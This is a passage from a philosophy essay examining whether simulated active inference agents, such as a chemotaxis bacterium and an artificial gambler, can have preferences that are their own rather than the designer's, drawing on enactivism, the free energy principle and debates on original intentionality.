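Man and Damasio's proposal for vulnerable soft robots still needs a designer to connect the damage sensors to the robot's choices and decide that less damage is better. If the designer reversed that preference, the same robot would seek out sharp edges, though it would be just as vulnerable. The paper doesn't report a working machine, so no experiment shows whether vulnerability would do more than give the controller more to regulate.

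Being easy to damage can't by itself make damage matter to a thing. A bicycle tyre is vulnerable, but a puncture matters only to the cyclist. Self-regulation, which Man and Damasio could add as a requirement, doesn't seem to be enough either. A tyre with a pressure sensor and a small pump would regulate itself, but a puncture would still seem to be the cyclist's problem. Enactive philosophers hold that having a perspective depends on being alive or organised like a living thing. They would say the tyre lacks this organisation because it doesn't make its own rubber, and because the rubber and the pump don't need each other to keep existing.

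## A simulated bacterium and the claim that it has norms of its own

Unlike a self-pumping tyre, a bacterium builds its membrane and enzymes out of what it takes in, and it dies if it takes in too little. Enactive philosophers therefore treat a bacterium swimming towards sugar as a basic example of a living thing with norms of its own. For the bacterium, sugar is good and poison is bad, whatever an observer thinks. In 2022 three researchers argued that an active inference simulation of this behaviour suggests a way to build artificial agents with norms of their own.

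### Running and tumbling

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves by running, which means swimming straight ahead, and tumbling, which leaves it facing a random direction. It runs for longer when conditions are improving, so it drifts towards food. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, simulated an agent that moves in this way. They chose chemotaxis as a simple test case and do not present their model as realistic biology. At each time step the agent observes either a positive chemical gradient, if it faces the source of the chemical, or a negative one, if it faces away. A real bacterium instead compares the current concentration with the concentration a moment ago.

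A run moves the agent forward by one unit. The agent has no information about its own location or the source's. Its generative model has two hidden states, one for each kind of gradient, and the designers gave it perfect knowledge of which observation goes with which state. It has to learn the transitions, meaning how likely each gradient is to follow a run or a tumble. It starts with random beliefs about them and updates these using Dirichlet counts, which the FrozenLake agent used to store its preferences.

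The modellers wrote the preference by giving every agent the prior belief that a positive gradient is more likely than a negative one. A vector called ρ, with one entry for each observation, encodes this belief and serves the same function as C. The published algorithm takes ρ as an input and never changes it.

A calculation with invented preferences of 0.9 for a positive gradient and 0.1 for a negative one shows how this produces chemotaxis. It assumes that the agent has learned the transitions well and is far enough from the source that about half of all directions count as facing it.

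| Agent faces | Action | Chance of a positive gradient next | Expected log preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source | Run | About 1 | −0.11 |
| The source | Tumble | About 0.5 | −1.20 |
| Away | Run | About 0 | −2.30 |
| Away | Tumble | About 0.5 | −1.20 |

The agent does best by running when it faces the source and tumbling when it doesn't. It needs to look only one step ahead, which is as far as the simulated agents looked.

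### Four ways of learning about the gradient

The full agent scores an action by adding its pragmatic value to its epistemic value, which here concerns the transitions. Tschantz and colleagues divided the pragmatic value by ten to keep the two in the same range, and note that shaping the preferences differently would have had the same effect. With the invented preferences, dividing by ten turns a 9-to-1 preference into one of about 1.25 to 1.

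They compared this agent with one that sought only preferred observations, one that sought only information and one that acted at random. After a period of learning, each agent started again 400 units from the source and had 1,000 steps to approach it, with learning switched off. Every agent now chose its actions by full expected free energy, including those that had ignored the preference while learning. The preference was therefore the same for all of them, and the test compared what they had learned about the transitions.

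| Agent while learning | Accuracy of its learned model | Failed to approach the source after 4,000 steps of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Full expected free energy | Lower than the next two | None |
| Information only | Highest | None |
| Random | About as high | None |
| Preferred observations only | Lowest | 36% |

An agent counted as successful if it ended more than 50 units closer to the source. Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps did not change the result. The full agent also needed less learning than the others to find the source. It learned most about running while facing the source, the knowledge required for chemotaxis.

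Tschantz and colleagues examined one of the failed models. The agent wrongly believed that tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing the source, so it tumbled constantly. Because it never ran, it never discovered its mistake. They call this a "bad bootstrap". When they gave a mistaken model of this kind to a full agent, it tumbled for the first 900 steps, until it had so little left to learn about tumbling that running became the better choice. It then learned that running worked and kept running.

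These results, like those from Mountain Car, are good evidence that curiosity helps. In a further simulation, which is more informative about preferences, Tschantz and colleagues reversed ρ so that the agents preferred negative gradients. The full agent and the agent seeking only preferred observations spent most of their time running away from the source, and learned most about running in that direction. The other two agents learned the same things as before.

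Chemotaxis doesn't depend on active inference. The simulated particles in *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025) acquired a similar search strategy through reinforcement learning. Those that could sense whether they were approaching the target swam for longer when moving towards it. An agent that climbs a gradient may therefore have a preference distribution, a reward function or neither.

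### Autonomy, adaptivity and habits

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) ask how engineers could build an agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. They observe that the information in a computer normally means something only to the people who use it. They begin with autonomy and adaptivity, two design principles that Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed in 2009.

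Enactive philosophers use "autonomous" in a stricter sense than the everyday one, which covers a self-driving car. In their sense, a system is autonomous when each of its processes helps to sustain another and depends on another, and when the processes would break down without this mutual support. They call the first condition operational closure and the second precariousness. In a living cell, the membrane holds the enzymes together and the enzymes make material for the membrane. A pebble can last for centuries, but it isn't autonomous because it does nothing to maintain itself.

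Ezequiel Di Paolo defined adaptivity in 2005 in terms of a boundary of viability, beyond which a system falls apart. An adaptive system distinguishes tendencies that carry it towards the boundary from those that carry it away, and turns the first kind into the second before it crosses. A bacterium does this when it leaves a patch where the sugar is running out. According to Froese and Ziemke, a system with both properties has a point of view, from which events are good or bad for its own continued existence.

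Engineers have found it hard to build machines that produce themselves as cells do. In 2003 Di Paolo suggested instead giving robots mechanisms "for acquiring a way of life, that is, with habits". A habit can have the same circular organisation as a cell. Performing it maintains the nerves, muscles and surroundings that make it easy to perform again, and it dies out if nobody performs it. Kiverstein and colleagues give the examples of smoking and of drinking coffee in the morning. Neither keeps a person alive, and smoking endangers life, but each makes some situations better than others for the person who has the habit, as when a coffee drinker is worse off with an empty tin than a full one.

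A toy robot shows how this could work without metabolism. Suppose it can go round a table to the left or to the right, and it takes whichever side has the stronger memory trace. On every lap both traces lose a tenth of their strength, and then the trace for the side it takes gains 1. A robot that always goes left ends up with a left trace of 10 and a right trace of zero, but it has to keep going left to maintain that habit. If someone blocks the left side, the left trace falls to 4.8 after seven laps while the right one grows to 5.2, so the robot now habitually goes right.

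The FrozenLake agent came close to having a habit of this kind, because each visit to the hole made another visit more likely. But its counts never decay, so its preference for the hole isn't precarious. One line of code could add decay to the counting rule, but it's hard to believe that this would make the hole matter to the agent.

An enactive philosopher could agree and still defend the proposal, because it concerns whole networks of habits. Kiverstein and colleagues quote the idea that a situation becomes meaningful through its contribution to "the stability and coherence of a sensorimotor repertoire". Someone who gives up coffee may also lose the morning newspaper and the chat with a neighbour. The table-circling robot would lose nothing comparable by changing direction, since going right works exactly as well as going left.

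### From expected free energy to an intrinsic norm

Kiverstein and colleagues describe such agents mathematically using the free energy principle, the claim that anything that keeps its form over time can be described as minimising free energy. Kiverstein had already helped bring the principle closer to enactive ideas in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* (Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2016). That paper treats the principle as an account of how living things organise themselves, and separates it from the theory that perception is unconscious inference.

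The principle applies to too many systems to distinguish agents from other things. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam gradually synchronize, and a physicist can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere active inference". They reserve "adaptive active inference" for systems that choose among possible actions based on the expected free energy of each, which a pendulum can't do.

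The simulated bacterium is their main example. They argue that the value it gives an action follows changes in its free energy. Falling free energy is a sign to the agent that it is doing well, and other researchers use the same quantity to model good and bad feelings. The agent changes how it relates to its surroundings in response to this feedback, so it shows adaptivity. They conclude that the imperative to minimise expected free energy "could serve as an intrinsic norm for an artificial agent".

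This account attributes more to the simulation than it contains. Kiverstein and colleagues describe a negative gradient as something like a toxic acid, but in the simulation it only means that the agent is facing away from the source. They describe tumbling as exploring and running as pursuing a goal. But an agent that faces away tumbles because only a tumble can turn it round, and the agent that recovered from the bad bootstrap first ran because it had more to learn from running. The algorithm works out what each of the two actions would probably lead to and chooses between them, with no step that compares current free energy with earlier free energy.

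Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity refers to a boundary of viability, which neither the simulated agent nor the agent on the frozen lake has.

One pattern in the simulation, the bad bootstrap, resembles a self-sustaining habit. A false belief makes the agent tumble constantly, and the tumbling preserves the belief. A few hundred steps of running would end both. If self-sustaining habits give rise to norms, even when the habits are harmful, then the constant tumbler has a better claim to a norm of its own than the agents that reached the source. Tschantz and colleagues count the constant tumbler as a failure, which is correct by the preference they wrote.

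### A norm that leaves the goal open

The rule "minimise expected free energy" requires an agent to bring about the observations it prefers and to learn along the way. It doesn't specify which observations those are. In that respect it is like the rule "follow the recipe", which is no help in deciding what to cook. The recipe in this case is ρ:

| Entries in ρ | What the full agent does |
|---|---|
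| Positive gradient preferred | Runs towards the source |
| Negative gradient preferred | Runs away from the source |
| Both equal | Chooses only for information |

Tschantz and colleagues ran the first two versions, and the third follows from the formula. All three agents obey the same norm equally well. But the second agent avoids the source, so the norm can't be what makes the source good for the first agent.

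The modellers also chose the norm, since they gave it to one kind of agent and had another act at random. As with the FrozenLake agent's learning rule, this doesn't by itself show that the norm isn't the agent's own. The norm might count as the agent's own simply because it is how the agent works. That argument doesn't apply to ρ, because the modellers could reverse ρ without changing how the agent works.

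A better defence is that an organism's preferences are not arbitrary. Kiverstein and colleagues report Friston's view that a living thing's model is built around the expectation that it will continue to exist. Preferences for warmth and food follow from that expectation, because the organism would die without warmth or food. This account fits real bacteria. According to *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, evolution has preset a bacterium's priors about its energy and the chemical contents of its body. A bacterium with these priors reversed would swim away from sugar and starve.

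The simulated bacterium with reversed preferences moved away from the source and came to no harm. The defence therefore works only for a system that already has something to maintain. In such a system, autonomy determines what the system prefers, and expected free energy is the method of pursuing it. The simulation contains this method but no autonomy. Kiverstein and colleagues partly accept this distinction, since they hold that the free energy principle needs enactive theory to solve the problem of meaning.

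Programs that choose actions by expected free energy have nothing at stake, and real bacteria, the standard example of creatures with their own norms, may not choose that way. *Born to act* describes bacterial chemotaxis as automatic, because signals pass directly from the receptors to the motor that moves the cell, and says it needs no desire. The paper distinguishes such reflexes from planning, in which an agent works out the consequences of its actions. If bacteria only react, they don't choose by expected free energy. Tschantz and colleagues cite some evidence that bacteria do use models, so the matter isn't settled.

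Free energy can fail to track survival in another way. *From Negentropy to Norms*, which assesses the free energy principle and enactivism as accounts of agency, describes free energy as a proxy that measures the expected mismatch between a system's model and its observations. A growing mismatch usually means danger for a well-adapted organism, but in the simulated agent it means only that the agent is facing the wrong way according to ρ.

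### Who decides what the agent can do

Designers also choose which options an agent considers. An agent in an open-ended world could do countless things, and it can't score them all to find out which are relevant. Kiverstein and colleagues admit that most active inference models "have avoided this question by pre-specifying the search space". In the chemotaxis simulation, the search space consists of two actions and a single step.

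They suggest that an agent with habits would rarely face this problem, because its past would already have made some actions stand out. This is plausible for a person making breakfast, who doesn't consider every possible action. But it is a hypothesis about agents that nobody had yet built in this framework, and the simulated bacterium can't test it because it has only two actions, too few for habit to narrow down.

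The designers also fixed what the agent can observe, as they did on the frozen lake. Even if the agent could rewrite ρ, it could never come to prefer warmth or the company of other agents, because it can observe neither.

Kiverstein and colleagues sketch how a model might include autonomy itself. Each part of the agent would have its own Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates a system from its surroundings. One part's activity would supply the inputs that another part needs to stay viable, so the parts would keep one another going, as the membrane and enzymes do. Kiverstein and colleagues call this case informal and leave the actual models to future work.

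The sketch relies on a list of the inputs each part needs. Kathryn Nave's criticism is that one can draw the Markov blankets only after working out how the system is organised. In a cell, chemistry determines what each part needs. In a program, someone would have to write the list for every part, so the designer of such an agent might have more preferences to specify than Tschantz and colleagues did. This would change if the parts broke down without their inputs, because a wrong list would then have consequences for the agent.

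### Whether new preferences could arise

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, argue that the free energy principle as it stands is in tension with enactive theory. One of their objections is that the principle's usual mathematics describes a system that keeps returning to the same set of states, with probabilities that don't change over time, whereas living things also change which states are possible for them over their history. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and a person who learns a skill can perceive and do things they couldn't before.

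When the list of outcomes is fixed, an agent can learn preferences only by shifting probability from one outcome to another, as when the FrozenLake agent came to favour the hole. People also acquire preferences about things that weren't on any earlier list, such as chess openings.

Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent balancing curiosity against its goals has to keep moving between patterns rather than settle into one, and that its path will depend on its history. They add that any system that learns a model of its environment changes with experience. The chemotaxis simulation supports this for beliefs, because some of the agents that sought only preferred observations ended up tumbling permanently while others learned to run. But every agent ended with the same ρ it started with. The reply explains how an agent's past could shape its beliefs and actions, but not how it could give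 the agent new preferences.

The other objection comes partly from Tschantz and Buckley, who helped build the simulated bacterium. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), which they wrote with Aguilera, Millidge and others, tested the principle's assumptions on very simple systems in which an agent and its environment influence each other weakly. The assumptions held only in a narrow range of cases, where the influence in the two directions was symmetrical. Living things rarely have this symmetry with their environment. A bacterium regulates its exchanges with the sugar around it, and the sugar does nothing comparable. Enactive philosophers consider this asymmetry essential to being an agent.

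Aguilera and colleagues also found that the free energy description can leave out a system's own history. They compare the description with the claim that a population maximises its fitness on average, which is of little use for predicting what a particular animal will do.

Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the principle's models are idealisations, so a real system can break the assumptions for a time and still fit the model on average over the long run. They also note that the simulated bacterium switches between running and tumbling by itself, which they consider a minimal form of agency. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the critics' derivations are largely correct but denies that they refute the principle. He conjectures that a version of the principle about whole paths through time, instead of momentary states, would avoid the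 problem.

Tschantz and colleagues could write an agent that computes expected free energy whether or not the principle holds for pendulums and cells. The objection matters for the idea that a thing's preferences come from its persistence alone. If everything that persists had to minimise free energy, we could infer a thing's preferences from the states it keeps returning to, without a designer specifying them. Aguilera and colleagues give reason to doubt that this inference works for most living things. Even where it does, we would have to attribute preferences to pendulums too, which is why Kiverstein and colleagues wanted a stricter test.

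### A model of autonomy and an autonomous model

At the end of their paper, Kiverstein and colleagues raise the objection that an agent may be a model of autonomy without being autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. They note that the simulated bacterium has no material body and exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings. One might argue, they write, that it doesn't yet possess autonomy and adaptivity, however well it models them. They leave this as a question for further research.

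How damaging this is depends on the kind of autonomy in question. Simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, just as a simulated stomach digests nothing. But a simulated chess player really does play chess, and a habit, a pattern of behaviour that lasts only because a program keeps performing it, may likewise be a real self-sustaining pattern even inside a computer. This is the main attraction of Di Paolo's proposal to start from habits. The proposal doesn't help the simulated bacterium, because its way of running and tumbling would have to fade with disuse, and its model stayed fixed throughout the test.

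Froese had earlier taken a stricter view, arguing with Shigeru Taguchi in 2019 that simulated agents can at best act as if they had norms of their own. An organism's existence depends on what it does, they said, while a simulated agent's does not. They also argued that in a fully deterministic simulation the rules already settle everything the agent does, so meaning cannot make a difference, and concluded that artificial agents need some indeterminacy.

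The point about existence is the stronger of the two. The simulated bacterium, like the creatures on Ackley and Littman's grid, does nothing to maintain itself. A programmer could easily add indeterminacy by letting a radioactive sample decide the direction of each tumble. Nobody could predict the agent's path, but it would still prefer to face the source because Tschantz and colleagues gave a positive gradient the larger entry in ρ.

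## Whether coming from a designer makes significance derived

Tschantz and colleagues made their simulated bacterium prefer a positive gradient so that they could study exploration. Heins gave his gambler a −4 for losing so that he could teach people to use pymdp. Many people would conclude from this alone that neither outcome matters to the agent. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent's preference distribution fixes what matters to it.
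2. A designer fixed that distribution to serve the designer's own purposes.
3. Whatever matters only through someone else's purposes has derived significance.
4. So whatever matters to the agent has only derived significance.

Step 2 is true of most of the agents described so far. It is less exactly true of agents that copy an expert or form preferences by a rule, because their designer chose the expert or the rule rather than the preferences themselves. Step 1 is a simplification, because an agent with a flat C still seeks information, though the designer also chose the formula that makes it do so. The argument depends most on step 3, the idea that a purpose given by someone else isn't really one's own. Philosophers first worked out this idea for meaning.

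### From meaning to mattering

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. A belief can be about icebergs, for example, but an iceberg is not about anything (Dennett and Haugeland 1987, *Intentionality*). In 1980 John Searle argued that computers lack this property. He imagined sitting in a room and using a rulebook to choose which Chinese characters to hand out in reply to the ones that came in. People outside would think he understood Chinese, though he didn't. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding, and that the symbols mean something only to the people who write and use the program.

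John Haugeland supplied the term "original intentionality" for what Searle thought computers lacked. He compared a computer's symbols with smoke signals, which get their meaning from people, but he doubted that this comparison could rule out original intentionality in every machine. A book does nothing about the claims printed in it, which is one reason people credit them to the author. If a robot acted on its opinions, defended them and changed them when evidence went against them, people would have good reason to call those opinions its own.

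Mattering can't be borrowed the way meaning can. A red pin on a map has a meaning, though only a borrowed one. Time matters to chess players, but nothing matters to their clock, even in a borrowed sense. So if the argument from design works, its conclusion is stronger than it looks. It would mean that losing matters to Heins and his students but not at all to the artificial gambler.

A thing can also have original meaning when nothing matters to it. Course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality IV* describe Fred Dretske's view that a compass is about magnetic north, in a very thin sense, because north causes the needle to point that way. This is true however people use the compass, but the compass is no worse off if it points south.

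Haugeland raised the possibility that a system can't really mean anything unless it has a stake in what it says. A philosopher who accepted this would have to find out whether anything matters to a robot before deciding whether its beliefs are its own.

### The robot and the sleeper

Daniel Dennett's *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) uses a story to test the idea that a designed thing's purposes are derived from its designer's. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century plans to sleep in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for four hundred years. If it stays in one place, somebody may decide to build a road there, so the owner puts it inside a robot that can look for energy and move out of danger. The owner will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers may have had the same idea, so it also has to compete with their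 robots and form alliances with them. It will take on projects of its own, some lasting a century, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission.

According to step 3, none of the robot's aims is its own, because the owner built it only to keep the owner alive. Dennett replied that people are in the same position. Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines, which carry genes into the next generation. If the owner's purpose makes the robot's purposes derived, our genes make ours derived too. Dennett accepted this, holding that nobody has original intentionality and that people differ from vending machines only in being much more sophisticated. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled being astonished that philosophers dismissed the point as too radical, although the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

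An obvious reply is that genes have no purposes. Dennett himself insisted that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, so it has no purposes from which anyone else's could derive. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) lists four claims that he seems to want, and finds that his discussion establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. Two of the four are that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality. These are hard to hold together, since the first depends on that distinction.

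This reply keeps human purposes from counting as derived, but only because nobody designed us. Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) contains a story about a human who was designed. A goddess called Diana assembles a human zygote atom by atom because she wants a certain event to happen thirty years later. She knows the laws of nature well enough to predict that the zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Mele uses the story to discuss free will, but it also bears on step 3. A toothache would matter to Ernie even though Diana chose every atom he started with for her own purpose, and it would still matter to him if she forgot her plan.

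The word "through" in step 3 covers both causal and conceptual dependence. *Symbols, Computation* (2012) draws this distinction for meaning, separating intentionality that is caused by someone else's from intentionality that depends conceptually on someone else's. In the conceptual case, saying that a symbol means something is just saying that somebody means something by it. The chess clock depends conceptually on the players, and it stops mattering as soon as they agree to ignore it. Ernie's toothache depends on Diana only as a cause.

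The argument from design fails on either reading of "through". If it means "because of", Ernie is a counterexample to step 3. If it means "only in the sense that someone else cares", step 3 is true, but step 2 doesn't support the conclusion, because knowing who typed C tells us only what caused it. Still, the argument's failure doesn't show that the gambler has anything like what makes a toothache bad for Ernie.

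### Functions that no designer intended

Ruth Millikan and Dretske tried to explain how a thing can have a purpose that doesn't come from a designer. Millikan argues that the purpose can come from selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals leave descendants with hearts. Pumping is therefore what a heart is for, and a heart that thumps without pumping has failed, whatever anyone thinks. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan calls this kind of purpose a "proper function".

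Dretske relied on learning instead to explain original intentionality. Suppose a pigeon pecks at a red light because pecking at red has brought it food. Some state of its brain signals red, and learning has connected that state to pecking because of what it signals. Nobody assigned the state this job. In correspondence with Dennett, Dretske allowed that an artefact could acquire original intentionality in the same way, though it couldn't have any when it left the factory.

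This view has the odd result that most active inference agents would acquire their own knowledge of how to get something only their designers chose, because learning changes their beliefs but not their preferences. The simulated bacterium learned from its own movements that running keeps it facing the source. By Dretske's standard, that belief might have a function that no designer gave it, but the bacterium did not learn its preference for facing the source.

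Trained preferences come closer to meeting Millikan's standard. By that standard, the preference network in Shin's car has the function of predicting an expert's next observation, because training kept the changes that improved its predictions. Developers who train a language model on ratings likewise keep changes that raise the reward model's score. A habit that emerges from this training can have the function of raising the score even if no developer foresaw or wanted the habit.

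Developers choose what to select for, so training is more like breeding than like evolution in the wild. But a breeder's purposes don't prevent things from mattering to the animal. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep, and a collie with nothing to do all day becomes miserable, whether or not anyone still wants it to herd sheep.

Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a moment when learning ends and the function becomes fixed, because only then can a departure from it count as a mistake. Artificial agents often have such a moment, since an engineer decides when to stop training, but this makes the designer's decision important again. AXIOM has no such moment because it keeps learning as it plays.

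A more serious difficulty is that having a function doesn't make anything matter to the thing that has it. A heart's function is to pump blood, but pumping matters to the animal, not to the heart. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without knowing the evolutionary reason for doing so. Millikan and Dretske show how a standard of success can exist without a designer's intention. The evolved creatures on Ackley and Littman's grid had such a standard, but it was still doubtful that anything mattered to them.

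### Friston on goals in machines

In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) propose a test for agency that takes no account of where goals come from. They distinguish systems that tend towards an end from systems that plan. A cup of tea cools to room temperature, but it has no model of what would happen if it did something else. A person who adds cold milk compares possible futures and picks one. Beni and Friston call the ability to model the consequences of possible actions temporal depth, and they argue that it explains why "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". They intend this measure to apply to artefacts as well as organisms, though they sometimes write only that such systems "appear to" plan.

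By this measure, Heins's gambler, which compares possible moves, ranks above Pezzato's industrial arm, which doesn't. Yet a person typed in the targets of both. Temporal depth describes how a system pursues a goal, not whose goal it is. In a footnote, Beni and Friston mention an older argument that a heat-seeking missile's purpose is intrinsic and doesn't depend on what its designers consciously intend. The missile will follow the heat whatever they intend, but this doesn't make a miss bad for the missile.

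Critics such as Wolfgang Stegemann complain that the theory takes preferences for granted. In a reader's comment on *AI and Agency*, an interview with Friston on the philosophy blog Brains, Stegemann argues that the theory describes systems as having preferences without explaining how goals arise, so it "does not dissolve teleology; it relocates it". He also asks who inside the system holds the preferences. That question is easier to answer, because a softmax turns C into probabilities without anyone inside the system holding the preferences.

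His main complaint is harder to answer for artificial agents. Beni and Friston measure the cost of an outcome by how surprising it is, given the states that the system characteristically occupies. For a person, scalding tea is surprising in this sense because a body that took in scalding liquid every day wouldn't last. The gambler characteristically wins because C ranks winning highest. Explaining C by the gambler's characteristic behaviour would therefore be circular, and the only other explanation is that Heins typed it in.

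### Swapping the preferences

If a designer's involvement doesn't settle whether a preference is the agent's own, something about the agent might. A programmer can easily replace the preferences in C without changing anything else in the agent, which may suggest that they aren't its own.

Suppose a programmer swaps two of the gambler's entries, so that Loss gets 2 and Reward gets −4. At first, the new agent expects either arm to win or lose with equal probability, as the old one did, so the swap doesn't affect the average and the agent still rates asking for a hint above pulling an arm. If the first two hints agree, it asks for both and updates its beliefs by the same amounts as before. Then it pulls the arm that the hints advised against. The same perception, memory and planning now serve the opposite end. The swap causes no conflict and leaves no plan that has stopped making sense, though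 one might expect at least one of these if losing had mattered to the original gambler.

The trouble with this test is that outside causes can change people's preferences too. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease make a few patients gamble compulsively, and the urge usually fades when they stop taking the drug. Few people would conclude that these patients' earlier lack of interest in betting wasn't their own, or that their love for their children isn't.

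But a patient like this often hides the betting, feels ashamed of it, and notices that the money was meant for the mortgage. The rest of the person reacts to the new preference. The artificial gambler has nothing that could react, because its C is used only to score actions. Swapping C reveals this isolation, which is less complete in some other agents. Shin's car chooses its actions from estimates of G that it learned under its old preferences. If a programmer gave it a network that preferred the valley floor, it would keep driving up the hill until further training changed those estimates. The old preference would leave a trace, though one closer to outdated information than to regret.

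### Having something to lose

Haugeland himself explained what computers lack by saying that they "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on his 1979 paper about language, retells one of his examples. A dog frightened his friend's pet rat, which ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She had to lower the jeans in public to get it out. Haugeland thought the story was funny mostly because she was embarrassed. Embarrassment requires a sense of self that can be "awkwardly compromised", and he held that a computer without one couldn't properly understand the story. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his view to large language models, treating care and the capacity to take responsibility as conditions for understanding anything.

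For Haugeland, then, what a person can lose is their standing in their own eyes. Hans Jonas, in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), started with the body. An organism keeps its form only by constantly replacing the material it consists of. It can't switch this process off like an engine, because it would soon cease to exist. Jonas thought that this constant need gives an animal purposes. He criticised the claim that a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful on these grounds, arguing that it serves a purpose without having one of its own.

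Bruineberg's *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'* gives a version of this idea for active inference, in which an animal has two distributions. The first covers the states the animal has to stay in to live. The second is its nervous system's estimate of the first, which the nervous system can't access directly. This estimate serves as the animal's preferences, and it can be wrong. For example, an animal that expected its body temperature to be 10 °C would act to reach that temperature and die.

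Bruineberg compares the brain to a "crooked scientist" who protects the theory "I am alive" by tampering with the evidence. When a person is under a scalding shower, all the evidence indicates that they are about to get burned. An honest scientist would accept that conclusion, but the person turns down the heat.

The hearing-aid agent has a preference but no conditions of life that the preference could fit. In the simulated trial, 14 of the 80 copies never got a yes. If each copy had given a yes a preference of 0.99, each refusal would have had a surprisal of 4.6 nats, and 80 refusals would have totalled 368 nats. Yet the 14 copies came to no more harm than the other 66. Changing the preference could have made it better or worse for a wearer, who might miss what her friend was saying, but not for the agent.

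One can object to Jonas that people care about much more than staying alive. A patient on a ventilator, whose body other people maintain, may care most about whether her daughter visits, even though the visit won't affect her survival. Bruineberg also thinks that accounts based only on keeping vital quantities within bounds explain too little of what animals do. Jonas's defenders can reply that metabolism is what gives a creature a point of view, and that many things besides survival can matter from that point of view.

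This is a fair answer, but it requires Jonas's defenders to show that only metabolism can provide a point of view, and the embarrassed woman with the rat had something at stake that had little to do with metabolism. Metabolism may also not be enough. A candle flame keeps its shape by constantly replacing its material, yet few people would say that a draught matters to the flame. The enactive conditions of autonomy and adaptivity are partly meant to exclude such cases.

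### Revising one preference in the light of others

Someone who works overtime to pay for a house by the sea can stop wanting the overtime if they inherit one, because their reason for it is gone. The grid-world agent with shaped goals couldn't make this adjustment, and would keep to its route even if tile 9 were walled off. A preference seems more like the agent's own if the agent can reconsider it when the reason for it no longer holds.

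Letting the agent rewrite C isn't enough. For the grid-world agent with a hard, unshaped goal, staying on tile 1 adds to its risk at every step. If it could choose its preferences as well as its actions, and tried only to lower its risk, the easiest solution would be to prefer tile 1 and stay there. Risk is zero whenever the preference distribution equals the prediction, so any agent that chose its preferences this way would come to prefer whatever was going to happen anyway.

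The agent could instead judge a new C by its old one. It would then foresee that if it preferred tile 1, it would never go to tile 9, and it would refuse the change. With only one preference, the agent either gives up its goal too easily or can never give it up. To do better, it needs several preferences, so that it can keep some fixed while it examines another.

These other preferences must come from somewhere too. A programmer could write a second layer that revises the preferences of the first, but would also have to write the second layer's preferences. The shop robot, with its prewritten behaviour tree, already works roughly like this. If being able to revise a preference makes it one's own, the agent seems to need an endless series of layers.

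People don't have an endless series of layers either, and nobody chose the values they started with. Otto Neurath compared human knowledge to a ship that sailors have to rebuild at sea, replacing one plank while standing on the others, and values can change in the same way. A person doesn't need a top layer as long as each value can eventually be revised in light of the others. The shop robot fails this test because it can't revise any of its behaviour tree. The robot carrying the sleeper might pass it. If another robot persuaded it that its mission wasn't worth another two centuries, that would look a lot like a change of mind, even though the owner would call it a malfunction.

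### Ann, Beth and the brainwashers

The ability to revise a preference is a fact about the agent's present state. Mele argued in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that such facts can't settle whether someone's values are their own. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after thinking carefully about her life, that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants more articles, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth the same values as Ann. The next morning Beth enthusiastically starts working Ann's hours, and when she reflects on her new values, she endorses them as fully as Ann does.

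Mele concludes that Ann's devotion to work is her own and Beth's isn't, although they now have the same values, so the difference must lie in their histories. Harry Frankfurt held instead that what counts is how a person relates to their desires now. On his view, someone given a completely new character by a manipulator is no less responsible for acting on it. This view has an advantage, since everyone's character comes from causes they didn't control. But it's hard to believe that nothing is wrong with Beth's new values, especially given what she valued the day before.

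Even if Mele is right, his cases don't support the argument from design. The brainwashers wronged Beth because they overrode values she already had and bypassed her ability to assess them. Mele's condition rules out values with this kind of history, but it doesn't require that values come from an approved source. Ernie meets the condition, although Diana planned him down to the last atom, because there was no earlier Ernie whose values she could override.

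The gambler also meets this condition, but that is no evidence that its preferences are its own. When Heins changed the −4 to 0, he did something to the gambler similar to what the brainwashers did to Beth. The cases differ because Beth had reasons for the life she lost, whereas the gambler had no reasons for its preference, only the value −4.
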